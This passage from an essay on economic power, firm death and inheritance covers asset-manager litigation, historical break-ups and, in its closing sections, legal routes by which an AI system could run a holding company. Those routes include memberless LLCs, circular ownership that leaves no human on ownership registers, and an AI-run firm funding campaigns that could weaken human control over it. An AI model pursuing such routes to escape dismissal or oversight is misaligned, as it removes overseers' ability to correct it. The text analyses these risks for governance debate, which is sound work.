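A court case about coal tests a stronger claim, that the three managers deliberately acted together. Eleven Republican-led states sued them in November 2024, and two more joined later. The states allege that the managers used their shares in coal companies to reduce output, and that this raised prices. They cite the managers' votes against directors and membership of climate groups, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024). The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement in the case in May 2025, which the Texas Attorney General welcomed as support in *Trump Administration Supports Attorney General Ken Paxton's Lawsuit Against BlackRock, State Street*.

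In August 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, but ESG Today reported that he noted the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy and called the circumstantial evidence "a close call". At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims are plausible, so the ruling does not establish that the managers did anything wrong. Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026) reported that State Street still calls the suit baseless. State Street and BlackRock were still fighting the case in April.

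For five years, the settlement bars Vanguard from pressing companies to cut carbon emissions or trying to influence them by threatening to sell their shares. During that time, Vanguard must also vote solely in the financial interests of each fund's investors. Taken literally, this voting requirement doesn't remove the motive in the airline example, because investors in a fund that holds every coal producer would gain from higher coal prices.

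Regulators have discouraged investor pressure on companies more generally. In February 2025, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, warned that a large investor that presses a company's executives to change policy may lose the right to file the short disclosure form meant for passive owners. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they worked out what the warning meant. The big asset managers' voting policies have also followed the political mood. Weil's *The Big Three & ESG* notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all dropped references to board diversity from their 2026 policies and expect less from companies on sustainability.

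The three managers are also giving clients some control over votes. Over about three years they have introduced programmes that let clients choose the policy the manager follows when voting their shares, such as one that favours environmental proposals or one that defers to management. Goswami (2025), in *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era*, describes the programmes as a retreat from political criticism. Vanguard's settlement commits it to offer such choices and encourage clients to use them. If many clients take part, the manager will no longer cast its votes as a single block, though it will still decide how to vote the shares of clients who never choose a policy.

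### AI systems and share votes

A large fund manager votes at thousands of company meetings a year, mostly within a few months. Many have relied on proxy advisers, firms that study the proposals and recommend how to vote. The two largest, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, have faced pressure from the Trump administration and Republican states. In January 2026 the asset-management arm of JPMorgan Chase, which has more than $7 trillion in client assets, stopped using such firms for its US votes and replaced them with its own AI system, Proxy IQ. JPMorgan believes it was the first large investment firm to do this. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers.

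Proxy IQ advises JPMorgan's portfolio managers, who formally still decide how to vote. But a manager with hundreds of ballots to cast may accept nearly every recommendation, which would give much of the real influence to whoever sets up the system. In a memo quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan promises to vote "solely in clients' best interests", but according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the bank may have replaced the old gatekeepers with itself. JPMorgan has not published how often its portfolio managers overrule Proxy IQ, which would be the most useful evidence on this point.

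### Attention and a shared plan

Investor AB spends about 0.07 per cent of its net assets a year on running costs, about the same as the fee on a cheap index fund. In 2025 that came to roughly SEK 760 million, which it could concentrate on 13 listed companies, about ten private ones and its stake in the private equity firm EQT. An index manager has to spend most of its fee on running the funds. Bebchuk and Hirst found that in the late 2010s each of the three managers had fewer than 50 staff to handle voting and company meetings for more than 10,000 companies. AI systems could make this work much cheaper, since software can read the papers for every meeting.

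More attention would not give the index managers' clients a common aim. The Wallenberg foundations, by contrast, have a stated purpose and a small group of relatives who have worked together for decades. The savers in an index fund include climate campaigners and coal miners, and most have never told the manager what they want apart from a good return and low fees. Even that aim gives little guidance when one company in the fund raises its profits by reducing those of others in the fund.

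Large asset managers' votes can put another investor's plan into effect. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, proposed new directors who would prepare the oil company for a shift away from fossil fuels. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each supported some of its candidates, and three of the candidates won seats on the board.

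## What ended economic power when firms died and when they did not

In 1911 the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, which dominated the American oil business, but let its shareholders keep everything they had owned. After the Second World War, the American-led occupation of Japan broke up the zaibatsu, the family-controlled pyramids of companies that dominated the Japanese economy, and also took the families' shares. Comparing the two cases gives a rough test of whether ending a firm is enough to end its owners' power.

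### Standard Oil

Standard Oil of New Jersey was a holding company whose subsidiaries refined and sold oil across the country. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it restrained trade unreasonably and split it into 34 independent companies that were supposed to compete with each other, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. Shareholders did not have to sell anything, and each received shares in all 34 companies in proportion to their old holding, according to The BizVault, a business history site. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, now owned about a quarter of each successor.

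Shares in most of Standard Oil's successor companies doubled in value within a year of the 1911 breakup, according to Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize* (1990). Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) puts Rockefeller's fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913.

It is less clear whether the break-up caused this gain. *Reappraising Standard Oil*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of antitrust law, says that the dissolution tripled Rockefeller's wealth. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) agrees that his fortune tripled, but finds no statistically significant abnormal returns, which are share price movements that the market as a whole does not explain, around the main events of the case. It concludes that investors expected the remedy to fail. On this evidence, the ruling itself neither hurt the shareholders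 nor made them rich. Growing demand for petrol probably explains part of the later rise. The number of motor vehicles in the United States more than doubled between 1910 and 1913, and an undivided Standard Oil would also have sold fuel to their drivers.

Investors had good reason to expect little change. Under the common-ownership formula from the airline study, a company gives a rival's profits a weight of exactly 1, the same as its own, when every shareholder owns the same percentage of both companies. All 34 companies were in this position on the day they separated. Their owners had no more reason to want competition than before, and only the managers' positions had changed. The incentive to compete could grow only as shareholders sold their shares in some of the companies and kept their shares in others.

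Standard Oil is also an imperfect example of firm death, because the New Jersey company survived as one of the 34 successor companies and later became Exxon. In 1999 it merged with Mobil, another successor. Rockefeller's own wealth eventually shrank because he gave most of it to his foundations and his son. When he died in 1937, he had only about $26 million left.

### The zaibatsu

The occupation of Japan set out to separate the owners from their companies permanently. In October 1946, officials of the Holding Company Liquidation Commission, the Japanese agency in charge of the break-up, loaded 46 sealed boxes of share and bond certificates onto two trucks at the headquarters of Mitsui and Mitsubishi. Ericson, in *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families*, values the certificates at ¥1.25 billion. The next month, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *Transfer of Zaibatsu Family Properties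 to Holding Company Liquidation Commission* (1946) extended the commission's powers to all the property of ten families. According to an internal memo, freezing their wealth would prevent them from investing their way back into power.

The commission also took the securities that 56 family members held personally, and the government made them give up their company posts. Occupation authorities worried that the families would keep control through relatives and loyal managers, so the Japanese government's *Law for Termination of the Zaibatsu Family Control* of January 1948 was meant to "eradicate personal tie" between the families and the companies. Of the 3,489 officers it covered, 691 obtained exemptions and 2,798 had to resign.

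A separate tax, the capital levy of 1946, took a large part of what the zaibatsu families had left. The Ministry of Finance proposed it to pay off the government's war debts, and it applied to all rich households. The rate rose from 10 per cent on wealth just above ¥100,000 to 90 per cent on wealth above ¥15 million. The ten largest zaibatsu family groups paid an average of 85 per cent. Mitsui Takanaga, head of one of the eleven Mitsui families, lost 87 per cent of the ¥47 million he declared.

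The families received compensation for their shares. Ericson found that the commission persuaded the occupation authorities to allow payment in cash, although the families needed the commission's permission to withdraw it. Most historians still report that the families were paid under the original plan, in government bonds that they could not sell or borrow against for ten years. Ericson also used the commission's records to estimate what the four largest groups of families received for their holding-company shares.

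| Families | Their share of the holding company | Paid-up value of their shares | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsui | 64% | ¥630 million | nearly ¥1,200 million |
| Mitsubishi (Iwasaki) | 48% | ¥340 million | almost ¥550 million |
| Sumitomo | 83% | ¥260 million | about ¥460 million |
| Yasuda | 100% | ¥145 million | ¥90 million |

Paid-up value is the amount shareholders originally put into a company, so three of the four groups made a profit on paper. That profit meant little, because between December 1945 and December 1950 the net assets of the 56 family members fell by 17 per cent in yen but 97 per cent in purchasing power. These figures imply that prices rose about 28-fold.

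Ericson therefore blames inflation above all, followed by the levy and a land reform, and considers the seizure of the shares comparatively mild. But this separates the causes too neatly, because the commission had turned the families' shares into cash during one of the worst inflations in Japanese history. Inflation is hardest on people with cash and bonds, while shareholders still own part of the factories, whose value tends to catch up with other prices eventually. If the families had kept their shares, they would have suffered in the late 1940s but would have owned much of the industry that grew so quickly over the next two decades.

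The families remained wealthy. Ericson calculates that before the levy they had 308 times the wealth of the average Japanese person too poor to pay it, and afterwards 47 times. Sumitomo Kichizaemon lost 89 per cent of his taxable assets but kept his forests, which the land reform did not cover, and he was still one of the highest taxpayers in Japan around 1970.

The former subsidiaries regrouped after the occupation ended in 1952, but the families no longer controlled them. Companies called Mitsubishi, Mitsui and Sumitomo again worked closely together. Each group had a large bank that lent to its members, the companies owned small stakes in each other, and their presidents met regularly. Pure holding companies remained illegal until 1997. A great-grandson of Mitsubishi's founder ran Mitsubishi Bank in the 1990s, but as a manager rather than an owner. Ericson found one clear case of a family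 regaining a company. The commission offered shares to employees first, and the staff of a hotel and golf resort that had belonged to the Ōkura family sold their shares to the family's head, Ōkura Kishichirō, to keep out a scrap-metal dealer.

Germany shows what might have happened in Japan if the authorities had returned the shares. Alfried Krupp owned the steel and arms company Krupp. An American court convicted him of using slave labour, sentenced him to twelve years in prison and confiscated his whole fortune. In January 1951 the Allied High Commissioner released him and cancelled the confiscation, and two years later he was running the company again. The family's ownership ended only after his death in 1967, when the company was heavily in debt and his son had renounced the inheritance.

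### Southern families after emancipation

Even if a state takes a family's property for good, the children may recover their position by other means. Emancipation gives economists an unusual chance to study this. By 1860, enslaved people made up about half of all the wealth that white Southerners reported. The Civil War ended slavery, and owners outside the District of Columbia received no compensation.

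*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white families who were equally rich in 1860 but held their wealth in different forms. For example, two families in the Deep South might each have had $20,000, one with $15,000 in enslaved people and $5,000 in land, and the other with the reverse. After emancipation and a 60 per cent fall in the region's land prices by 1870, the first family would have had $2,000 left and the second $6,000. If losing money holds the next generation back, the first family's sons should have done worse.

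The researchers used the 1860 and 1870 censuses, which recorded the wealth people reported, and a list of slaveholders from 1860. They followed about 200,000 heads of household to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. In *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), an American Economic Association interview, Boustan says that even small slaveholders lost about 20 per cent more than equally rich families with other kinds of property, and that the largest lost 50 to 70 per cent more.

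By 1900 the sons had almost caught up with the sons of those other families, and by 1940 the grandsons had caught up completely. Ager and colleagues' 2019 working paper had reported that the grandsons overtook their counterparts in education and occupation. The researchers credit marriage and family connections more than business skill. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders, often from families that had lost less, and their in-laws could help them start businesses or find office jobs.

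The census of 1900 did not ask about wealth, so the researchers estimated each son's wealth from his occupation and where he lived. A merchant with one shop therefore counts the same as a merchant with a hundred. These estimates can show that the sons were comfortable, but not whether any regained a great fortune. The researchers also compared the sons with other Southerners, who had become poorer too. By 1870, white Southerners had at least 50 per cent less wealth than Northerners who had been at the same level in 1860. About a quarter of that loss was still visible among the sons in 1900, and a tenth among the grandsons.

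Emancipation also left most planters with their land, and proposals to give it to freed people had failed by 1866. The planters lobbied for vagrancy laws and other restrictions that made it harder for Black workers to leave or bargain for better terms. Families that had lost their property in enslaved people could therefore still use the law to raise the value of their land.

### The grandchildren of China's landlords

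In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the Chinese Communist Party took land from landlords and rich peasants and gave it to poorer families. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, it kept many children of this old elite out of higher education. Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror and colleagues studied the results in *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), using archives, census data and a modern household survey. The survey records the class label that officials had given people's grandparents, so the researchers could compare the descendants of the old elite with everyone else.

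The revolution removed the elite's economic advantage for a generation. But the grandchildren, who grew up mostly after the Cultural Revolution, earned about 16 per cent more than people from other families and had about 11 per cent more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues found signs that the families had passed on attitudes to work and education, and that ties between relatives had survived. Something similar may have happened three centuries earlier, after the fall of the Ming dynasty. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) reports that elite families kept their status while the worst-damaged regions suffered lasting harm. The families most exposed to the destruction put more effort into preparing their sons for the civil service examinations, which gave them an education that invaders could not confiscate.

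An income 16 per cent higher, like the small advantage of the Florentine surnames, is far from economic power. Kalsi and Ward point out that studies of this kind test whether the descendants of an elite do better than average or reach the top quarter, not whether they return to the top 1 per cent. The findings from China and the American South are therefore mainly evidence that the descendants of expropriated families did better than average, and are consistent with expropriation having ended most of these families' economic power.

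### The fall in top wealth shares, 1914 to 1950

The largest decline in the economic power of the rich in modern history happened without a revolution in most of the countries affected. Before the First World War, the richest 1 per cent owned well over half of all private wealth in France and about two thirds in Britain. By 1950, their share was roughly a third in France and a little under half in Britain. In the United States, the top 1 per cent's share fell by almost ten percentage points between 1929 and 1940.

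Wartime destruction accounts for little of the fall, although war is the most obvious explanation and Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017) argues that only violent shocks have ever reduced inequality by much. Piketty calculated that Britain's national capital shrank by about four years' worth of national income between 1914 and 1950, while wartime destruction came to less than a tenth of one year's. He attributes much of the loss to how governments paid for the wars and to the policies that followed. Rich families sold foreign investments and lent the money to the state, and then inflation reduced the value of the loans. Rent controls and nationalisation also lowered the price of what they still owned.

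Inflation cannot be the whole explanation either. Between 1913 and 1950, prices rose about a hundredfold in France, which ruined anyone living on bonds, but only about tripled in Britain, and the top share fell a long way in both countries. Taxes may have mattered more in Britain, where the top rate of estate tax rose from 20 per cent in 1914 to 80 per cent in 1949. A family that paid 80 per cent once every 30 years would lose the equivalent of about 5 per cent a year, more than most fortunes earn after spending. But many families avoided the tax by giving property away early, and the highest rates came too late to explain much of the fall before 1950.

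Sweden does not fit Scheidel's argument well. It stayed out of both wars, yet the share of private wealth owned by its richest 1 per cent fell from more than half to about a third. The American decline between 1929 and 1940 also happened in peacetime. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), Daniel Waldenström prefers an explanation based on growth. Over the twentieth century, ordinary people acquired houses and pensions on a large scale, which lowered the share of the rich. This explains the decades after 1950 well but is less convincing for the years before, when the rich clearly lost a great deal.

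The death of firms plays a minor part in all of these accounts. Companies also failed in large numbers between 1870 and 1913, when American wealth was becoming more concentrated, according to most of the estimates Kalsi and Ward cite. The Great Depression is the best evidence that firm deaths mattered more. So many companies failed or nearly failed at once that a broad portfolio gave little protection, and American share prices fell by almost 90 per cent between 1929 and 1932. Even then, most of an investor's losses came from the falling value of companies that survived.

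### What firm death did limit

Running a company that fails often ends a manager's career at that level. Stuart Gilson (1989), in *Management Turnover and Financial Distress*, studied American companies that had defaulted, gone bankrupt or renegotiated their debts. In any given year, 52 per cent of them replaced a senior manager, and those who left did not work for another listed company for at least three years. Shareholders who have money elsewhere can invest in another company immediately.

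Founders are in a similar position to managers if everything they own depends on one business. *Forbes* estimated the fortune of the Brazilian businessman Eike Batista at $30 billion in 2012. He controlled listed companies in oil, shipbuilding, ports and mining, but they were less diversified than they looked because the shipbuilder's main customer was to be his oil company. When the oil wells produced much less than he had promised, the companies failed together and he lost almost everything.

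A monopoly or a political privilege usually belongs to a particular company and can end with it. The East India Company had a legal monopoly of British trade with Asia and governed much of India with its own army. Parliament ended the last of its trading monopoly in 1833 and its rule of India in 1858, and the company closed in 1874. Its shareholders lost their influence over how India was ruled, but they had received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 per cent a year since 1833, and when the company closed the government paid them £200 for every £100 of stock. Competition can also end a monopoly without any firm dying. Standard Oil's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90 per cent to less than two thirds by 1911, mostly because new companies had found oil in places it did not control.

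### Whether losing a common aim matters most

Breaking up a company can also destroy its ability to pursue a single aim, even if all its parts survive. Hirai (1997) describes an attempt to prevent this at Mitsubishi. Before the war, committees of senior managers from the holding company and the operating companies had coordinated the group. The holding company tried to keep these committees going informally while the commission was liquidating it, but failed because the operating companies had become independent and no longer had to follow its instructions.

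Standard Oil provides better evidence, because its break-up at first left the same people owning the successor companies in the same proportions. Yergin tells how William Burton, a chemist at the company's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, developed a process that roughly doubled the petrol obtained from a barrel of oil. He asked the directors in New York for $1 million to build the equipment, and they refused because they thought it too dangerous. After the break-up, the board of the newly independent Indiana company approved the project. The change in policy therefore came from splitting up the management.

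These two cases support the view that firm death limits purpose more than wealth. Rockefeller kept his money through the break-up, and the Mitsubishi companies kept their factories, but neither group could keep acting as a single organisation. Wei's argument about long-term plans also depends on this kind of limit.

The loss of a common aim may not always be the most important limit. Southern planters had no holding company, but they still obtained labour laws that suited them because thousands of landowners wanted the same thing. People who already share an interest need much less organisation to do harm together. The laws would have affected workers in much the same way whether or not the planters had a plan.

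The Wallenberg family's long-term involvement in Swedish industry continued through the deaths and mergers of companies in Investor AB's portfolio, which makes it harder to rely on firm death as a limit on economic power. The aim belonged to the owner, which appointed directors to each new company to carry it out. The occupation authorities in Japan seem to have understood that an aim could survive with either owners or managers, since they took the zaibatsu families' shares and also removed the managers.

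## How an AI system could come to run a holding structure

An owner's long-term aim lasts only while somebody carries it out, and human heirs and managers die, quarrel or change their minds. An AI system could take over some or all of their work at a holding company. The system's power would depend largely on who could dismiss it.

### Who could dismiss the AI system

The mildest change for the family in the hotel example, which owned 60 per cent of a holding company with hotels and oil fields, would be to use an AI system as an adviser. It would recommend what to buy, how to vote and whom to appoint, and human directors would decide, as JPMorgan's portfolio managers formally do with Proxy IQ. The directors could stop using it at any time, but Burri warns in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* that such systems could be so useful that managers become complacent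 and leave them in charge in practice. The programmers might then be the only people with real influence over the company, and company law has few or no rules for programmers.

A family that no longer wanted to be involved could make the AI system the manager. People would still own the shares, and the directors would probably still be human. Delaware, the legal home of about two thirds of the largest US companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. But the directors could sign whatever the system decided.

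To dismiss the system, shareholders would have to elect directors willing to cancel its contract. A family that voted together could do this at a single meeting. If 40 cousins had inherited equal parts of the family's 60 per cent, 34 of them would have to agree, or 24 if the endowment voted its 15 per cent with them. If a perpetual trust held the shares, the heirs would have no votes and would usually need a court to remove the trustee. The owners might also depend on the system's own reports to learn whether it was doing badly.

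An entity with no human owner has no shareholders who could hold that meeting. Creditors could force it into bankruptcy if it didn't pay them, a court could dissolve it for breaking the law, and the firm that supplied its computing could cut it off. But if the entity paid its bills and obeyed the law, none of them would have much reason to act. A purpose trust, which has no human beneficiary, could come close to this result, but company lawyers have mostly debated the case of a company whose only owner leaves.

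### A company with no members

The American limited liability company (LLC) has members instead of shareholders, and it takes most of its rules from a private contract called the operating agreement. According to Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, such a contract can give legal effect to the decisions of a computer program. It might say, for example, that the company will buy whatever shares the program lists on the first day of each month. That clause binds the company like any other. Bayern, a law professor, had first described the full method in 2014:

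1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does what the program decides.
3. She transfers her money, and the program itself, to the company.
4. She leaves, and nobody replaces her.

The company is still a legal person, so the program needs no rights of its own.

The last step is the doubtful one. Under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that the operating agreement can override this rule, because it is not on the model law's list of rules that no agreement can change. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), doubted that courts would accept a reading that the laws' drafters had never intended. The model law also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a judge could decide that it ends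 when the last member leaves. No published ruling seems to have settled the question.

Bayern (2019) answers that the number of members hardly matters. The founder could stay on as the only member, with a contract that stops her from changing the operating agreement. Or the company could have thousands of members who can act only unanimously, which in practice means never. This is a good answer, because a human owner with no practical power would be much easier to arrange than a company with no owner. However, a company without members has nobody to ask a court to dissolve it. Under the model law, a member can make that request if the company can no longer reasonably carry on its business, and the agreement cannot take away the court's power to grant it.

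Bayern, Burri and several colleagues also looked for similar methods in German, Swiss and British law. Burri says that most of the methods they found stretch rules meant for temporary phases in a company's life. For instance, an entrepreneur might drag out the legal period for winding up a company so that the AI system could keep using the company. This would be an unreliable way to hold a fortune for generations, since a judge could end the delay at any time.

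One permissive jurisdiction might be enough, though. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, and Bayern concludes that an autonomous entity lawful in one jurisdiction could probably operate in others. Burri is less sure about other countries, which recognise foreign companies partly because they know what those companies are for, and may not accept such a new use.

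Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts that the method works but considers it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that companies with no human controller would have their greatest advantage over human-run companies in crime and terrorism. A program could also hide behind a company's legal identity. He doubts any government could enforce a ban, because companies can move easily between jurisdictions, many of which compete for their registration fees.

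The argument about crime is weaker for a holding structure that buys ordinary shares. Such a structure needs accounts with banks and brokers, which normally have to find out who controls a company before dealing with it. Regulators can also find and freeze its shares more easily than hidden cryptocurrency. LoPucki's point about moving between jurisdictions applies equally to a law-abiding entity, and perhaps more so, since it could afford good legal advice.

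### State laws on software and personhood

Several American states have already changed their company law to give software a formal role. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) puts some of its rules into programs called smart contracts, which run on a blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers. Its members usually vote with digital tokens. Vermont passed a law for such companies in 2018, and Wyoming, Tennessee, Utah and New Hampshire have followed.

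Wyoming's original 2021 law allowed a DAO to leave management to its smart contracts, as long as somebody could update them. It also dissolved any DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year. In Tennessee, at least one member must sign the founding document, but the state's general definition of a person includes companies, so one DAO could perhaps set up another. These laws make it easier for an AI system to vote, because a program that controls the right cryptographic key can use tokens just as a person can, though none of the laws was meant to create ownerless companies.

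Other laws try to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah banned its courts and agencies from recognising AI personhood in 2024. The idea behind these laws is popular. In a June 2026 poll cited in *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), 77 per cent of registered voters said people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, and only 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually qualify for legal rights or personhood.

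Brakel, who works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, has two main objections to personhood. A company could set up an AI entity to take risks that it would not take itself, and let the entity fail when things went wrong. An AI system can also produce thousands of copies of itself with nearly the same interests. The first objection applies to ordinary subsidiaries too, as the hotel company's unpaid creditors found out. (The argument that AI systems with property of their own would be safer is a separate matter.)

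Bans on AI personhood do little to stop an AI system from running a company, because Bayern's method gives the legal rights to the company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as directors or managers. But a human director could still sign everything an AI system recommended. To prevent that, a law would have to require people to make certain decisions themselves, and someone would have to check that they did.

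### Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations"

In May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. In a *Financial Times* article that June, he described a new category of "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, his plan would make human shareholders optional and require companies to disclose their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. Milei argued that AI systems acting independently in unpredictable settings cannot exist without limited liability, which he compared to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602.

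The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), dated the day before the bill went to Congress, is more cautious than his article. It creates the "automated company", which is a company of any type that uses AI agents or autonomous algorithms and needs no staff for its ordinary operations, and the DAO, which is a separate type of company. An automated company must include "Automatizada" in its name.

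| Subject | Milei's public description | Draft of 28 May |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Human shareholders optional | A company needs at least one person to contribute capital, but that person can be another company; a DAO must know who owns each stake |
| Management | AI agents or robots run the company | Managers are people or companies, and a company that serves as manager must appoint a human being to do the job; a DAO needs a human legal representative |
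| Liability | Limited | The company pays for harm with its own assets; managers who use AI must still configure and supervise it |
| Beneficial owners | Companies must disclose them | A DAO must have technical means of answering official requests to identify them |

Accounts of the bill conflict on the most important points. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes a company that AI agents could own and operate with no shareholders, but stresses how often the bill still requires a human. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the version sent to the Senate as allowing boards made up of AI agents. The draft's rule on managers contradicts that reading. The wording may have changed in the last day, but the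 draft provides for humans who answer for AI systems, which is much less radical than an ownerless company.

Under the draft, shareholders could normally dismiss a manager at any time without giving a reason, but a company's founding rules could require a good one. A manager who disputed the reason would then keep the job until a court or arbitrator decided, unless the court or arbitrator ordered a temporary removal. A founder could therefore appoint a human manager who had promised to follow an AI system and make that person hard to remove. In a simplified type of company, the draft also lets each share carry any number of votes. DAOs could not manage other companies, but the draft generally lets companies own shares in one another, so a DAO could probably own other companies and elect their managers.

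The draft imposes fairly weak personal liability. The person who sets up a DAO has unlimited liability for the costs of creating it, but registration ends that liability for legitimate debts. The human representative is liable only for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or breaking the law, the company's rules or its instructions. If a DAO has no money, someone with a large claim against it might therefore have nobody else to collect from.

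Critics focus on this gap. According to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*, Judge Julián Benito Flores told senators that a person must always answer for the algorithm. Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports that Argentina's main industrial association wants both new forms removed because of the legal uncertainty. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

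Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, since officials could deal with a named company instead of anonymous software. That is a reasonable argument for registration, but not for making so few people responsible for a registered company's debts. Ybarra reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026) that Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the reform, told the Senate the new companies would be no less safe than existing ones. He has also called the reform an "experiment", according to Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026).

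The Senate had not passed the bill by early October 2026. In August, after weeks of objections, the government decided to change the rules on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said the new version would require humans to take responsibility. The changes had not appeared by September, when more than 30 organisations asked her to delete both new forms. The organisations also wanted a human to authorise in advance any significant action that a company takes through AI. A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*) also covers automated companies, but its title includes "human responsibility".

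### The gap in ownership registers

Disclosing beneficial owners is useful only if there is somebody to disclose. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as a natural person. Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, explains how AI systems could make this definition hard to apply.

Some uses of AI create no new problem because a person stays in control. She might use it to forge an identity or to register hundreds of companies automatically. If she wrote a program that bought gold below one price and sold it above another, she would be making the decisions in advance, much as the settlor of a trust does. A new problem arises when an AI system makes its own decisions in ways that even its developers cannot predict. A founder with no technical knowledge who only paid for the system would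 own the company without controlling it. A register could still list her because of her shares, and she could be legally responsible for what the company did.

In the hardest case, someone asks a freely available AI system to make money, and the system sets up companies that the person doesn't own. Tax Justice Network compares this with an old technique called circular ownership. For example, John sets up Company A, which sets up Company B, and he then transfers his shares in A to B. Each company now owns the other, and no person appears in the chain of ownership. Investigators can usually still find John, because he runs the bank accounts and signs the contracts. If an AI system did those jobs, there might be no person for them to find. Circular ownership would also avoid the doubts about LLCs without members, since each company would be the other's member.

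When a company has no identifiable owner, international standards call for naming a senior manager instead. For an AI-run company, the register might then show a director who has never made a decision. American registers may contain even less. A 2021 law required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the US Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. An LLC set up there by Bayern's method would have no beneficial owner to report, and it would be exempt from reporting anyway.

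The Tax Justice Network proposes counting anyone who benefits financially from a company as a beneficial owner, as Colombia already does for people with a right to dividends. Registers would then need to record bank accounts, assets and payments as well as names. Those who benefit could also be held liable for harm the company causes. This approach should work well as long as people use AI-run companies to enrich themselves.

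A rule that identifies owners by the payments they receive would work less well for a structure designed to last. If a holding company reinvested all its profits for 50 years, it would pay nobody, and regulators applying the rule would find no owner. They could register any human heirs with a future right to the money, but those heirs might not yet be born.

### Human control at the top

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes letting AI systems run companies under human control. An AI system would manage the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets and sign contracts. A holding company controlled by a natural person would own the operating company and act as its director. The holding company could veto decisions and shut the AI system down. Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, is preparing a trial in Cyprus.

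Further rules would limit what the AI system could do. The operating company could not take part in weapons development or violate human rights. It would keep secure logs of important decisions, publish quarterly reports and have an outside audit every year. Serious violations would immediately suspend its independence, and the holding company would take over. If the operating company closed for good, any remaining assets would go to its stated purposes.

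The main advantage of this arrangement over an ownerless company is that it is clear who can dismiss the AI system. Brensing also says that the holding company bears ultimate legal liability, but limited liability would protect it from the operating company's debts, just as it protected the owner of the bankrupt hotels. Brensing relies on courts to pierce the corporate veil when someone abuses the structure, but courts do this only in unusual cases. A guarantee from the holding company, or compulsory insurance, would give injured people a more reliable source of payment.

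Under the plan, half of the operating company's net profits would pay for research, legal work and political campaigning on AI governance and the possible recognition of artificial entities. The other half would stay in the company to expand its abilities and keep it stable. An AI system that ran the company successfully would therefore be funding a campaign that might one day weaken human control over it.

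For a lasting owner, the most important omission is that none of the listed prohibitions stops the operating company from buying other companies. If it bought others, the AI system would be running a holding structure with one human-controlled company at the top. The person controlling that company would have to review decisions across the whole group to use the veto well. She would also need a successor when she died or retired, so the old problem of finding heirs who share an aim would return at the one level that depends on a human. A limit on owning shares in other companies would keep the AI system's work small enough to supervise, but it would also rule out the kind of portfolio that survives the death of firms.

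### Trials of AI-run businesses

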